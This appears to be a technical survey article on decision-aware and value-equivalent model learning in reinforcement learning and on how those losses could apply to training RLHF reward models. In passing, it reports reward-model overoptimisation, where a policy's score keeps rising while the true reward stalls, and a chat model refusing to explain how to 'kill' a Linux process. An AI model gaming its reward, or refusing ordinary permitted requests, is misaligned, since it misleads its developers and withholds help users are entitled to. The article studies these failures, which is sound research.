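# Decision-aware and value-equivalent learning as a template for training reward models

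## World models, reward models and the objective mismatch they share

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that bring a high numerical reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also learns a *world model*, which predicts how its surroundings will change and what reward it will receive, and uses it to choose actions without trying them all in reality. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT and is still a common stage in training language models, relies on a different learned model, the *reward model*, which scores a language model's responses in place of a human judge.

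Engineers train both world models and reward models, roughly speaking, to predict well, and then use them to train or steer a *policy*, the rule that chooses actions. But a model can predict well and still lead to a bad policy. Since at least 2017, researchers in model-based reinforcement learning have been building "decision-aware" losses, which weight a model's errors by their effect on the decisions made with it. People who train reward models face a problem that looks similar, so they might be able to use similar losses.

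### Basic concepts

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple:

$$(S, A, M, R, \mu, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $M(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward, $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as the simplest example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and $M$ describes how the room warms and cools. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise.

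A policy gives the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

For the thermostat, "on below 70, off otherwise" is a policy. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that the policy collects:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a thermostat that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The aim of reinforcement learning is a policy with the highest expected return, which Wei and colleagues write $J_M(\pi)$. The value function is the expected return from a particular starting state:

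$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

A room at 69°F has a higher value than a room at 50°F under any sensible policy, because there is no reward until the cold room warms up.

Most algorithms estimate values by some version of the Bellman update:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a}\left\{ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[V(s')\right] \right\}$$

The update replaces the current estimate for a state with the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted expected estimate for the next state. To evaluate a fixed policy, the update averages over that policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. The transition probabilities $M$ enter this formula only through an expected value, so a learned substitute for $M$ can be wrong in many details and still give the right update if it yields the same expected value.

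### The model-based loop

The program does not know $M$ and has to learn it. In the basic algorithm that Wei and colleagues set out, it acts in the environment with its current policy and stores what happened, fits a world model $\hat M$ to the stored data, improves the policy with the help of $\hat M$, and starts again. The fitting step is nearly always maximum likelihood:

$$\max_{\hat M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\left[\log \hat M(s' \mid s,a)\right]$$

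This picks the world model that makes the recorded next states most probable. In the improvement step, some algorithms train a policy on simulated experience. Others make a new plan at every time step by simulating many action sequences in the world model, then carry out the first action of the best sequence.

There is a respectable argument for fitting by likelihood, known as the simulation lemma. In the version that Wei and colleagues quote, it limits the gap between the return that the world model predicts for a policy and the return that the policy really earns:

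$$\left|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute size, $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ is the world model's error on the kind of data it was fitted to, and $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the policy that collected those data. If both $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ and $\epsilon_\pi$ are small enough, the world model's forecasts are trustworthy. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is already 10,000, so both must be very small. Wei and colleagues add two practical objections. In a complex environment, the model error may not vanish even with unlimited data, because the model class is too limited or misspecified (no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth). And keeping the policy close to the old one defeats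 the purpose of improving on it quickly.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF starts from a language model that already follows instructions. For a prompt $x$, the model produces two or more responses $y$, and people say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and then train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

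The step from comparisons to scores uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores. If $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one,

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

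$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss. Minimising the average loss over the dataset is maximum likelihood estimation, the same method used to fit the world model. The network is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number.

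Policy training then maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Lambert describes this penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. It plays a role similar to that of a small $\epsilon_\pi$ in the simulation lemma, keeping the policy in the region covered by the learned model's training data.

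The optimisation itself is usually a policy-gradient method. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where the advantage $A$ says how much better a response scored than the policy's average for that prompt. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. The well-known algorithms (PPO, GRPO and others) differ mainly in how they estimate $A$ and how they keep each step from being too large.

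The penalised objective also has an exact solution, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The scores sit in an exponent, divided by $\beta$, and this has a consequence for anyone who judges a reward model by its fit. Take a pair in which the chosen response already leads by 5, and raise the lead to 6. The Bradley-Terry loss drops from 0.007 to 0.002, which hardly registers in an average over thousands of pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one in the optimal policy go up by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

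A reward model can also be used in best-of-$n$ sampling, which avoids the compute needed to train the language model further. The language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size. Researchers often use best-of-$n$ as a baseline for the full training procedure, and according to Lambert it typically moves the output much less far from the reference policy than reinforcement learning does.

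RLHF is a degenerate Markov decision process. The prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the episode ends after that action. The response does not determine the next prompt, so there are no transitions to learn, and implementations usually set $\gamma = 1$. The Bellman update reduces to the expected score of a response.

### How objective mismatch got its name

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between prediction and control in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They define objective mismatch as the problem that arises when someone optimises one objective in the hope that a second, often uncorrelated, one will improve too. They trace it to system identification, the engineering practice from which the field took its way of fitting models. Engineers in that practice gather practically unlimited data from the whole range of states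 and fit one global model for any later task. Model-based reinforcement learning kept their training criterion even though the conditions that justified it no longer hold, because a learning agent has little data, most of it clustered along the paths toward its goal.

Their main experiment used two standard simulated tasks: cartpole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, and half cheetah, where it makes a two-legged figure run. They took 1,000 world models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, all trained with a leading planning algorithm called PETS. For each they compared the log-likelihood of a dataset with the reward that a planner earned using the model, averaged over ten trials. Lambert and colleagues found these correlations:

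| Data on which they measured likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy data | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state-action space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

If likelihood were a perfect guide to control, every entry would be 1, but some low entries are weaker evidence against it than others. The whole-space samples overlap little with the data that PETS collects, so a low likelihood there often means only that a model predicts poorly in states the task never visits. The 0.07 for half cheetah on expert data comes from rewards that fall into two clusters, which the paper links to early failures in some trials from which the program could not recover. The on-policy row is probably the fairest test, and it shows a real but loose link between prediction and control.

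Two further experiments strengthen the case. When the team tested the cartpole controller after every pass through the training data, reward peaked at a quite different time from the best validation loss. After 500 passes, the validation loss was still falling slowly, but the controller had already got worse. The team also deliberately searched for a bad model. They started from a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, using a search that lowered reward and heavily penalised any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. High likelihood therefore does not guarantee good control, though the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training produces such a model.

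Some of the gap may come from how likelihood is measured. The correlation improved somewhat when Lambert and colleagues validated on whole trajectories instead of randomly shuffled transitions, as one would expect if planning depends on chains of predictions. Wei and colleagues also point out that, from a Bayesian standpoint, the standard approach of learning from single transitions is optimal if the policy takes full account of the remaining uncertainty about the model. Doing so is generally intractable, so in practice the policy treats one fitted model as the truth. *Mismatched No More* observes that such a policy may then end up in the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Conversely, a policy can act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate model.

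The term is still in use. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) applies it to simulated humans in robot training, which researchers mostly grade by how closely they resemble real people and seldom by what a robot learns from them.

### The same diagnosis for reward models

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applied the idea of objective mismatch to RLHF. In model-based learning, two parts can be mismatched, the world model and the policy. Lambert and Calandra argue that RLHF has three, the reward model, the policy and the evaluation, because a chat model is evaluated separately from its reward. People tend to assume that all three are aligned with one another.

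The link between reward model and policy most closely resembles the 2020 problem. Developers take a rising score as a sign of a better policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its main title with Lambert's textbook, describes the difficulty as a change of distribution. The reward model learns from one set of responses, but the optimised policy produces another, and a good fit to the first doesn't guarantee a good fit to the second. The result can be overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the true reward (what the designers want) stalls or falls. Lambert's textbook reproduces an example from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2022 split a preference dataset in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model, and after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that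 model no longer carried over to the other. This check would miss errors common to both reward models, so the true reward may have stalled sooner.

The next link is between the reward model and evaluation. Developers select reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model orders as the labels do. Lambert and Calandra put the usual ceiling at 60 to 75% and ask what explains the shortfall, since disagreement among labellers and real faults in the model lower the figure in the same way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that ranking accuracy also often correlates poorly with how well the trained policy performs.

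Lambert and Calandra think the link between policy and evaluation contributes least to the mismatch, but it is the easiest place to see it. *DR Tulu* (2025) gives a recent example, a research agent trained on scores from a language-model judge rather than a Bradley-Terry reward model. A version that skipped the preparatory fine-tuning reached a higher training reward but did worse in the final evaluations, which used different judges. Among runs from the same starting model, reward and evaluation scores usually rose together. The mismatch may therefore appear mostly when comparing runs from different starting models, though the developers left that question for later work.

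In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert calls the RLHF problem "the same mismatch, one level up". This seems right as a description of the structure, but the evidence is uneven. The 2020 paper measured correlations over thousands of models, whereas *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper that argues from the analogy and from known failures of chat models. It cites the Llama 2 chat model's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process as a symptom of mismatch. Lambert's textbook now attributes such refusals largely to system prompts and to developers' guidelines for choosing data, and calls it inaccurate to blame the training method.

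Research on world models commonly takes the reward as known and learns the transitions, while RLHF has to learn the reward and has no transitions to learn. Apart from this difference, the parts of the two settings correspond as follows.

| Part | Model-based reinforcement learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Learned object | World model: the probability of the next state, given state and action | Reward model: a score for a response, given the prompt |
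| Training data | Transitions that the program records as it acts | Pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one |
| Training loss | Negative log-likelihood of the observed next state | Negative log-likelihood of the observed preference (Bradley-Terry) |
| Optimiser | Planning, or policy training inside the world model | Policy gradient with a KL penalty, or best-of-$n$ sampling |
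| Source of truth **(doubtful match)** | The environment, which returns a real next state and reward for any action the program tries | Human judgement, which developers sample through comparisons |

The last row is the doubtful one, because Lambert and Calandra themselves expect that many solutions from model-based reinforcement learning will not apply directly, since the environment in that setting supplies a true reward.

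## Theory from model-based reinforcement learning: losses that count only decision-relevant errors

Most decision-aware losses come from taking apart the proof of the simulation lemma. The proof begins with a single Bellman update. Replacing the true probabilities $M$ with a learned model $\hat M$ changes only the expected value of the next state, so for one state and action the result changes by

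$$\gamma\left|\sum_{s'}\big(M(s'\mid s,a)-\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,V(s')\right|$$

Nobody knows the right $V$ before planning, so the proof gets rid of it. Hölder's inequality bounds the sum by the total absolute error in the probabilities times the largest absolute value that $V$ takes. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the probability error by the KL divergence:

$$\left|\sum_{s'}(M-\hat M)\,V\right|\;\le\;\|M-\hat M\|_1\,\|V\|_\infty\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,\hat M)}\;\|V\|_\infty$$

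Maximum likelihood minimises an estimate of that KL divergence, so it lowers an upper bound on the decision-relevant error. Versions of this argument appear in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022).

Errors in single updates then pile up over time. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, state the result for $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. If $\hat Q$ is what a planner computes from the learned model, and rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then

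$$\max_{s,a}\left|Q^*(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a)\right|\le\frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_p\,r_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward and $\epsilon_p$ the largest total error in the transition probabilities. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is there because values can be as large as $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the other because the same mistake recurs at every later step. Take $\gamma=0.99$, $r_{\max}=1$, a perfect reward and $\epsilon_p=0.01$. The bound is then 49.5, when no policy can earn more than 100.

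### Where the guarantee gives out

A model of limited capacity keeps some error however much data it gets, and maximum-likelihood training distributes that error based on probabilities alone. The 2018 paper on Wasserstein distance describes an extreme case in which the value function is the same in every state. Any model then yields a perfect Bellman update, yet a likelihood fit may need many samples before any guarantee holds.

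Policy shift is a separate problem, because an improved policy visits states that the old one seldom reached. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, quotes a bound by Janner and colleagues that keeps the two sources of error apart. It applies to algorithms that start from real states and simulate only $k$ steps ahead:

$$J_M(\pi)\ge J^{\text{branch}}(\pi)-2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{(\gamma^k+2)\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{k\,(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

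Here $J^{\text{branch}}$ is the return estimated with the simulated steps, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on the old policy's data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the distance between the new policy and the old. If the model fits that data perfectly, $\epsilon_m$ is zero but the terms in $\epsilon_\pi$ remain. With $\gamma=0.99$, $k=1$ and a policy shift of just 0.01, the penalty is then about 206 times $r_{\max}$. This exceeds the largest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing, although real algorithms do far better than this worst case.

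Control engineers ran into the capacity problem first. They responded with identification for control, which fits the model for the controller that will use it and accepts errors that this controller can tolerate. Nikishin and colleagues credit early work in optimal control and econometrics with the observation that recovering a system's true parameters can be the wrong goal when the model class is limited.

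### Three outcomes and two models

A small example shows what goes wrong. An agent can "stay", which is worth 0, or "go", which leads to one of three outcomes. Suppose the model class contains only two models, A and B.

| | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first outcome (value 1) | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the second outcome (value 1) | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
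| Probability of the third outcome (value −10) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| KL divergence from the truth | 0 | 0.021 | 0.781 |
| Expected value of "go" | −0.1 | 0.45 | −0.1 |
| Best action | stay | go | stay |

Model A has a much higher likelihood than model B because it is close to the truth on every outcome. But A gives the disaster half its true probability, so an agent that plans with it goes when it should stay. Model B is badly wrong about how probability is split between the first two outcomes, but they are worth the same, so B still gives exactly the right expected value.

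The inequalities above hold for both models but are too loose to help much. For A, they bound the error in expected value by about 2.05, while the actual error is 0.55. For B, the bound is 12.5 and the actual error is zero. Because "stay" beats "go" by only 0.1, the inequalities can guarantee the right choice only when the KL divergence is below 0.00005.

### Putting the value function back into the loss

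In 2017 Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed to skip both inequalities and penalise the error in the update itself. Their method is value-aware model learning, or VAML. For a known value function, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_V(\hat M)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat M}[V(s')]\Big)^2\right]$$

In the example, model A has a loss of $0.55^2\approx0.30$ and model B a loss of 0, so VAML picks B.

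The difficulty is that the value function depends on the model, which does not exist yet. The original version of VAML therefore guards against the worst case in a class $\mathcal F$ of value functions that the planner might end up with:

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\sup_{V\in\mathcal F}\;\mathcal{L}_V(\hat M)$$

According to *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), this is conservative but still a tighter objective than the KL divergence. How conservative it is depends on $\mathcal F$. If we add to the example a second candidate value function that assigns 10 to the first outcome and 0 to the others, model B's worst-case error becomes 5, because it underrates the first outcome's probability by 0.5, while model A's is still 0.55. Minimizing the worst-case loss then selects model A again, which leads to the wrong action.

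If $\mathcal F$ contains all functions that change no faster than some fixed rate between neighbouring states, the VAML loss becomes a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This result, proved in a 2018 paper, ties VAML to a well-studied family of losses. But a Wasserstein distance contains no information about the task beyond which states are near each other, so using such a large class gives up most of the original idea of counting only decision-relevant errors.

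Farahmand's iterative version (IterVAML, 2018) drops the worst case. It starts with an estimate $V_0$, fits a model using $\mathcal L_{V_0}$, performs a Bellman update with that model to get $V_1$, refits the model using $\mathcal L_{V_1}$, and so on. In each round, the model has to be accurate only for the current value estimate. If its loss is zero, the update is the same as it would be with the real environment. Farahmand proved error bounds for both steps but left open how well the algorithm would work in practice. Voelcker and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such losses had tended to do worse than likelihood.

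In practice the true expectation of $V(s')$ is also unknown, so the program substitutes the value of the next state that it recorded:

$$\hat{\mathcal L}_V(\hat M)=\sum_i\Big(V(s'_i)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)}[V(s')]\Big)^2$$

This is ordinary regression on values. If the program computes the expectation under each model exactly, chance variation in the recorded states adds the same amount to every model's expected loss (10.89 in the example), so it does not affect which model's is lowest.

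### How many models are good enough

VAML asks how to find a good model for a given task. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which models count as good in the first place. They write $\mathcal T_\pi v$ for the result of applying the Bellman update of policy $\pi$ to a function $v$, and $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v$ for the same update under the learned model. Choose a set $\Pi$ of policies and a set $\mathcal V$ of functions. The learned model is value equivalent to the true one for these sets if

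$$\mathcal T_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }v\in\mathcal V$$

The more policies and functions these sets contain, the fewer models pass. In the three-outcome example, if the only function is $(1,1,-10)$, every model that gives the disaster a probability of 0.1 passes, no matter how it divides the other 0.9. Adding the function $(1,0,0)$ also requires the first outcome to have probability 0.6, which leaves only the true model.

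The general case works the same way. With the reward known, each pair of a policy and a function gives one linear equation per state that the transition probabilities must satisfy. A function that is a linear combination of functions already in $\mathcal V$ adds nothing, because its equation follows from theirs. For $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, Grimm and colleagues bound the dimension of the set of equivalent transition models by

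$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big)$$

The bound multiplies the number of policies by the number of functions because a model must give the right result for each function under each policy. With ten states and four actions, a transition model has 360 free parameters. Four policies, one for each action, are enough to cover all policies. Each further independent function then lowers the bound by 40, and the tenth lowers it to zero, leaving only the true model.

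The true model satisfies every equation, so adding demands can never exclude it. It does exclude simpler models that would have served, and if the chosen class cannot represent the truth, there may be nothing left. This is why Grimm and colleagues want $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$ to contain no more than planning requires. If the agent can only represent value functions that are weighted sums of $d$ fixed features, for instance, it is enough to get those $d$ features right. The corresponding loss adds up the violations:

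$$\ell_{\Pi,\mathcal V}(\tilde m)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\big\|\mathcal T_\pi v-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v\big\|$$

They also prove that maximum likelihood can miss an equivalent model even when the class contains one. Choosing A over B is an example.

A difficulty remains in the choice of $\mathcal V$. Most functions of the state are not the value function of any policy. If the state includes a television playing in the background, "brightness of the television" is a function of the state, and a model that must be equivalent for all functions has to predict the programme. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove such demands by comparing the results of $k$ successive updates instead of one. As $k$ grows, repeated updates converge to the policy's value function from any starting point, so in the limit the condition becomes simply

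$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

This condition no longer requires a choice of functions, only a choice of policies $\Pi$. Many models satisfy it even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, since it doesn't restrict how the television behaves in the model. All of these models are sufficient for planning, because if every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, the best policy in one is also the best in the other.

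Deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, are enough on their own. Without further information, one cannot safely omit any of them, because the omitted policy might be the only optimal one. Nikishin and colleagues use a much weaker condition, requiring only that the model's update leave the single function $Q^*$ unchanged. This also guarantees an optimal policy, but anyone who knew $Q^*$ would not need a model.

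Computing $\tilde v_\pi$ afresh after every change to the model would be expensive. The 2021 paper shows that this is unnecessary. A model is properly equivalent for $\pi$ exactly when its update leaves the true value function $v_\pi$ where it is, which gives the loss

$$\ell(\tilde m)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\big\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^{\,k}v_\pi\big\|$$

for any number of steps $k$. The program still needs $v_\pi$, which takes data and computation to estimate. Grimm and colleagues prove that an approximate $v$ will do, at the price of an extra error proportional to the distance between $v$ and $v_\pi$.

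### MuZero

The best-known algorithm of this kind came before the theory of value equivalence. MuZero, which DeepMind built, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without access to their rules. It turns an observation into a list of numbers, the hidden state $z_t^0$, and a learned network then predicts the hidden states $z_t^1,\dots,z_t^K$ that follow a sequence of actions. No part of the loss asks it to reconstruct what the screen or board would look like. Grimm and colleagues write a simplified version of the loss as

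$$\ell(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(V_{t+k}-v(z_t^k)\big)^2+\big(r_{t+k}-\tilde r(z_t^k)\big)^2\Big]$$

The functions $v$ and $\tilde r$ predict a value and a reward from the hidden state. The target $V_{t+k}$ is the discounted sum of the next $n$ real rewards plus an estimate of the value after that, which MuZero gets from a tree search over possible moves. The actual program sorts values into bins, uses a classification loss, and also trains a policy to imitate the search. Because the errors in $v(z_t^k)$ depend on both the value function and the predicted hidden state, the same loss trains both.

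Grimm and colleagues (2021) show that, under a mild smoothness assumption, the square of the proper value-equivalence loss for the current policy is at most a constant times the expected MuZero loss, so reducing the MuZero loss limits the value-equivalence loss. However, this bound covers only one policy, and the guarantee of optimal planning requires value equivalence for all deterministic policies. Rawat also points out that nothing in a pure value loss keeps the model accurate after the policy changes. Grimm and colleagues propose storing earlier policies and including their value functions in the loss.

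The second reservation concerns the proof, which relies on an average of squared differences never being smaller than the squared difference of the averages. The gap between the two consists of variances. A training algorithm can lower the MuZero loss by shrinking this gap without bringing the averages any closer, which makes possible the calibration problem described at the end of this section.

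### Keeping predictions near the data

IterVAML has another weakness when a neural network represents the value function. Its loss evaluates $V$ at states that the model predicts, and early in training these may be far from any states in the data, where the network's output is meaningless. If the network happens to give such a state the right value, the loss doesn't push the model to change its prediction, and the model can get stuck there after the value function next changes.

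Voelcker and colleagues avoid this by evaluating the value function only at recorded states. They assume that the model makes a single prediction $f(s,a)$ for the next state and that this is close to the recorded $s'$. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

$$V(f(s,a))\approx V(s')+\nabla V(s')^\top\big(f(s,a)-s'\big)$$

Substituting this into the IterVAML loss cancels $V(s')$ and leaves

$$\sum_i\Big(\nabla V(s'_i)^\top\big(f(s_i,a_i)-s'_i\big)\Big)^2$$

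The gradient measures how sensitive the value is to each coordinate of the state. Unfortunately, errors in different coordinates can cancel. If the gradient is $(4,1)$ and the prediction is off by $(1,-4)$, the contributions are $4$ and $-4$ and the loss is zero, although the prediction is far away and the Taylor expansion no longer holds. So the paper replaces the square of the sum with an upper bound in which each coordinate counts separately:

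$$d\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s'_i)\right)^2\big(f_j(s_i,a_i)-s'_{i,j}\big)^2$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For the same prediction this gives $2\times(16+16)=64$. The result, called VaGraM, is the usual squared error with a weight for each coordinate of each sample. An error of 0.1 in the first coordinate costs sixteen times as much as one in the second.

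VaGraM applies value awareness more cautiously than IterVAML, which lets a model minimize its loss by predicting a strange next state that has the same value as the recorded one. When all of VaGraM's weights are positive, the recorded state is the only perfect prediction for a sample, as in ordinary regression. The weights matter when the model cannot predict every coordinate accurately, because they determine which coordinates it gets wrong. A coordinate with a gradient of zero drops out of the loss entirely, though the paper reports that this seldom happens at more than a few points.

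### Weighting transitions by their effect on the policy gradient

Policy-gradient algorithms don't need to compute an optimal value function, so the error that matters for them is in the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* penalises that error directly and shows that the KL divergence bounds both its loss and VAML's.

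D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, keep likelihood and change the weights. Their algorithm, GAMPS, takes states and actions from real trajectories and uses the learned model only to estimate $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the return that follows each action under the current policy. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square root of an average KL divergence. The average gives most weight to state-action pairs that the policy is likely to reach after passing through situations in which a change to $\theta$ would strongly affect its choices. Minimising this bound leads to weighted maximum likelihood:

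$$\max_{\hat M}\;\sum_i\sum_t\omega_t^i\,\log\hat M(s_{t+1}^i\mid s_t^i,a_t^i),\qquad \omega_t^i=\gamma^t\;\rho_t^i\;\sum_{l=0}^{t}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_l^i\mid s_l^i)\big\|$$

The factor $\gamma^t$ discounts later transitions. The importance weight $\rho_t^i$ is the probability of the actions so far under the current policy divided by their probability under the policy that collected the data. It corrects for policy shift, at least where the old data cover the new behaviour. The last factor adds up how sensitive the policy's choices have been to $\theta$ up to that point.

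Suppose training can change only the second choice in a three-step trajectory with $\gamma=0.9$. The gradient norms are 0, 2 and 0, and the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to make that second choice. The transitions then have weights of 0, 3.6 and 3.24. The first has zero weight because it precedes any choice that training could change, while the third has a positive weight because it is a consequence of the second.

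GAMPS would not help the agent in the three-outcome example. Its weight depends on the trajectory up to the current action, not on what happens next, so all three outcomes of "go" get equal weight and model A is still chosen. GAMPS puts more weight on some situations than others, but unlike VAML, it does not ignore errors about the outcome that leave the expected value unchanged.

### Differentiating through the planner

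The most direct approach treats planning as one step in a long calculation and trains the model on the final result. Nikishin and colleagues pose it as a bilevel problem, in a form that goes back to the econometrician John Rust. If $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal B^\phi$ for the Bellman update under the model, the problem is

$$\max_{\phi,\,Q}\;J(\pi_Q)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad Q=\mathcal B^\phi Q$$

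The inner problem is the constraint that $Q$ must be what a planner would compute from the model. The outer problem maximises the return that the resulting policy $\pi_Q$ earns in the real environment. Both the update and the policy use smooth substitutes for the maximum, which is not differentiable everywhere.

The chain rule splits the gradient into three parts:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\pi}\cdot\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial Q}\cdot\frac{\partial Q}{\partial\phi}$$

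The policy-gradient theorem supplies the first part and ordinary calculus the second. For the third, one could record every iteration of the planner and differentiate backwards through them all. The implicit function theorem makes that unnecessary. Write the constraint as $f(\phi,Q)=Q-\mathcal B^\phi Q=0$. Then, at the solution,

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial\phi}=-\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\phi}$$

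In a world with one state, one action and a modelled reward $\phi$, the constraint is $Q-\phi-\gamma Q=0$. The formula gives $dQ/d\phi=1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, which matches the result of differentiating the solution $Q=\phi/(1-\gamma)$ directly. The formula uses only the final $Q$, regardless of how the planner computed it. With many states, the formula involves inverting a large matrix, and Nikishin and colleagues have to approximate for neural networks.

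A variant of the method uses the Bellman error of $Q$ on real transitions as its outer objective. If that error is at most $\epsilon$, then $\hat Q$ is within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this bound has a factor of 100, compared with 10,000 for the likelihood bound. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the same proof works for any model, whatever loss produced it. The tighter bound comes from measuring the error in the update itself instead of bounding it through the probabilities.

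Nikishin and colleagues mention two examples of differentiating through other planners. Amos and colleagues worked on linear systems with quadratic costs, where the optimality conditions take the place of the Bellman constraint. Tamar and colleagues built an approximate version of the Bellman iteration into a neural network.

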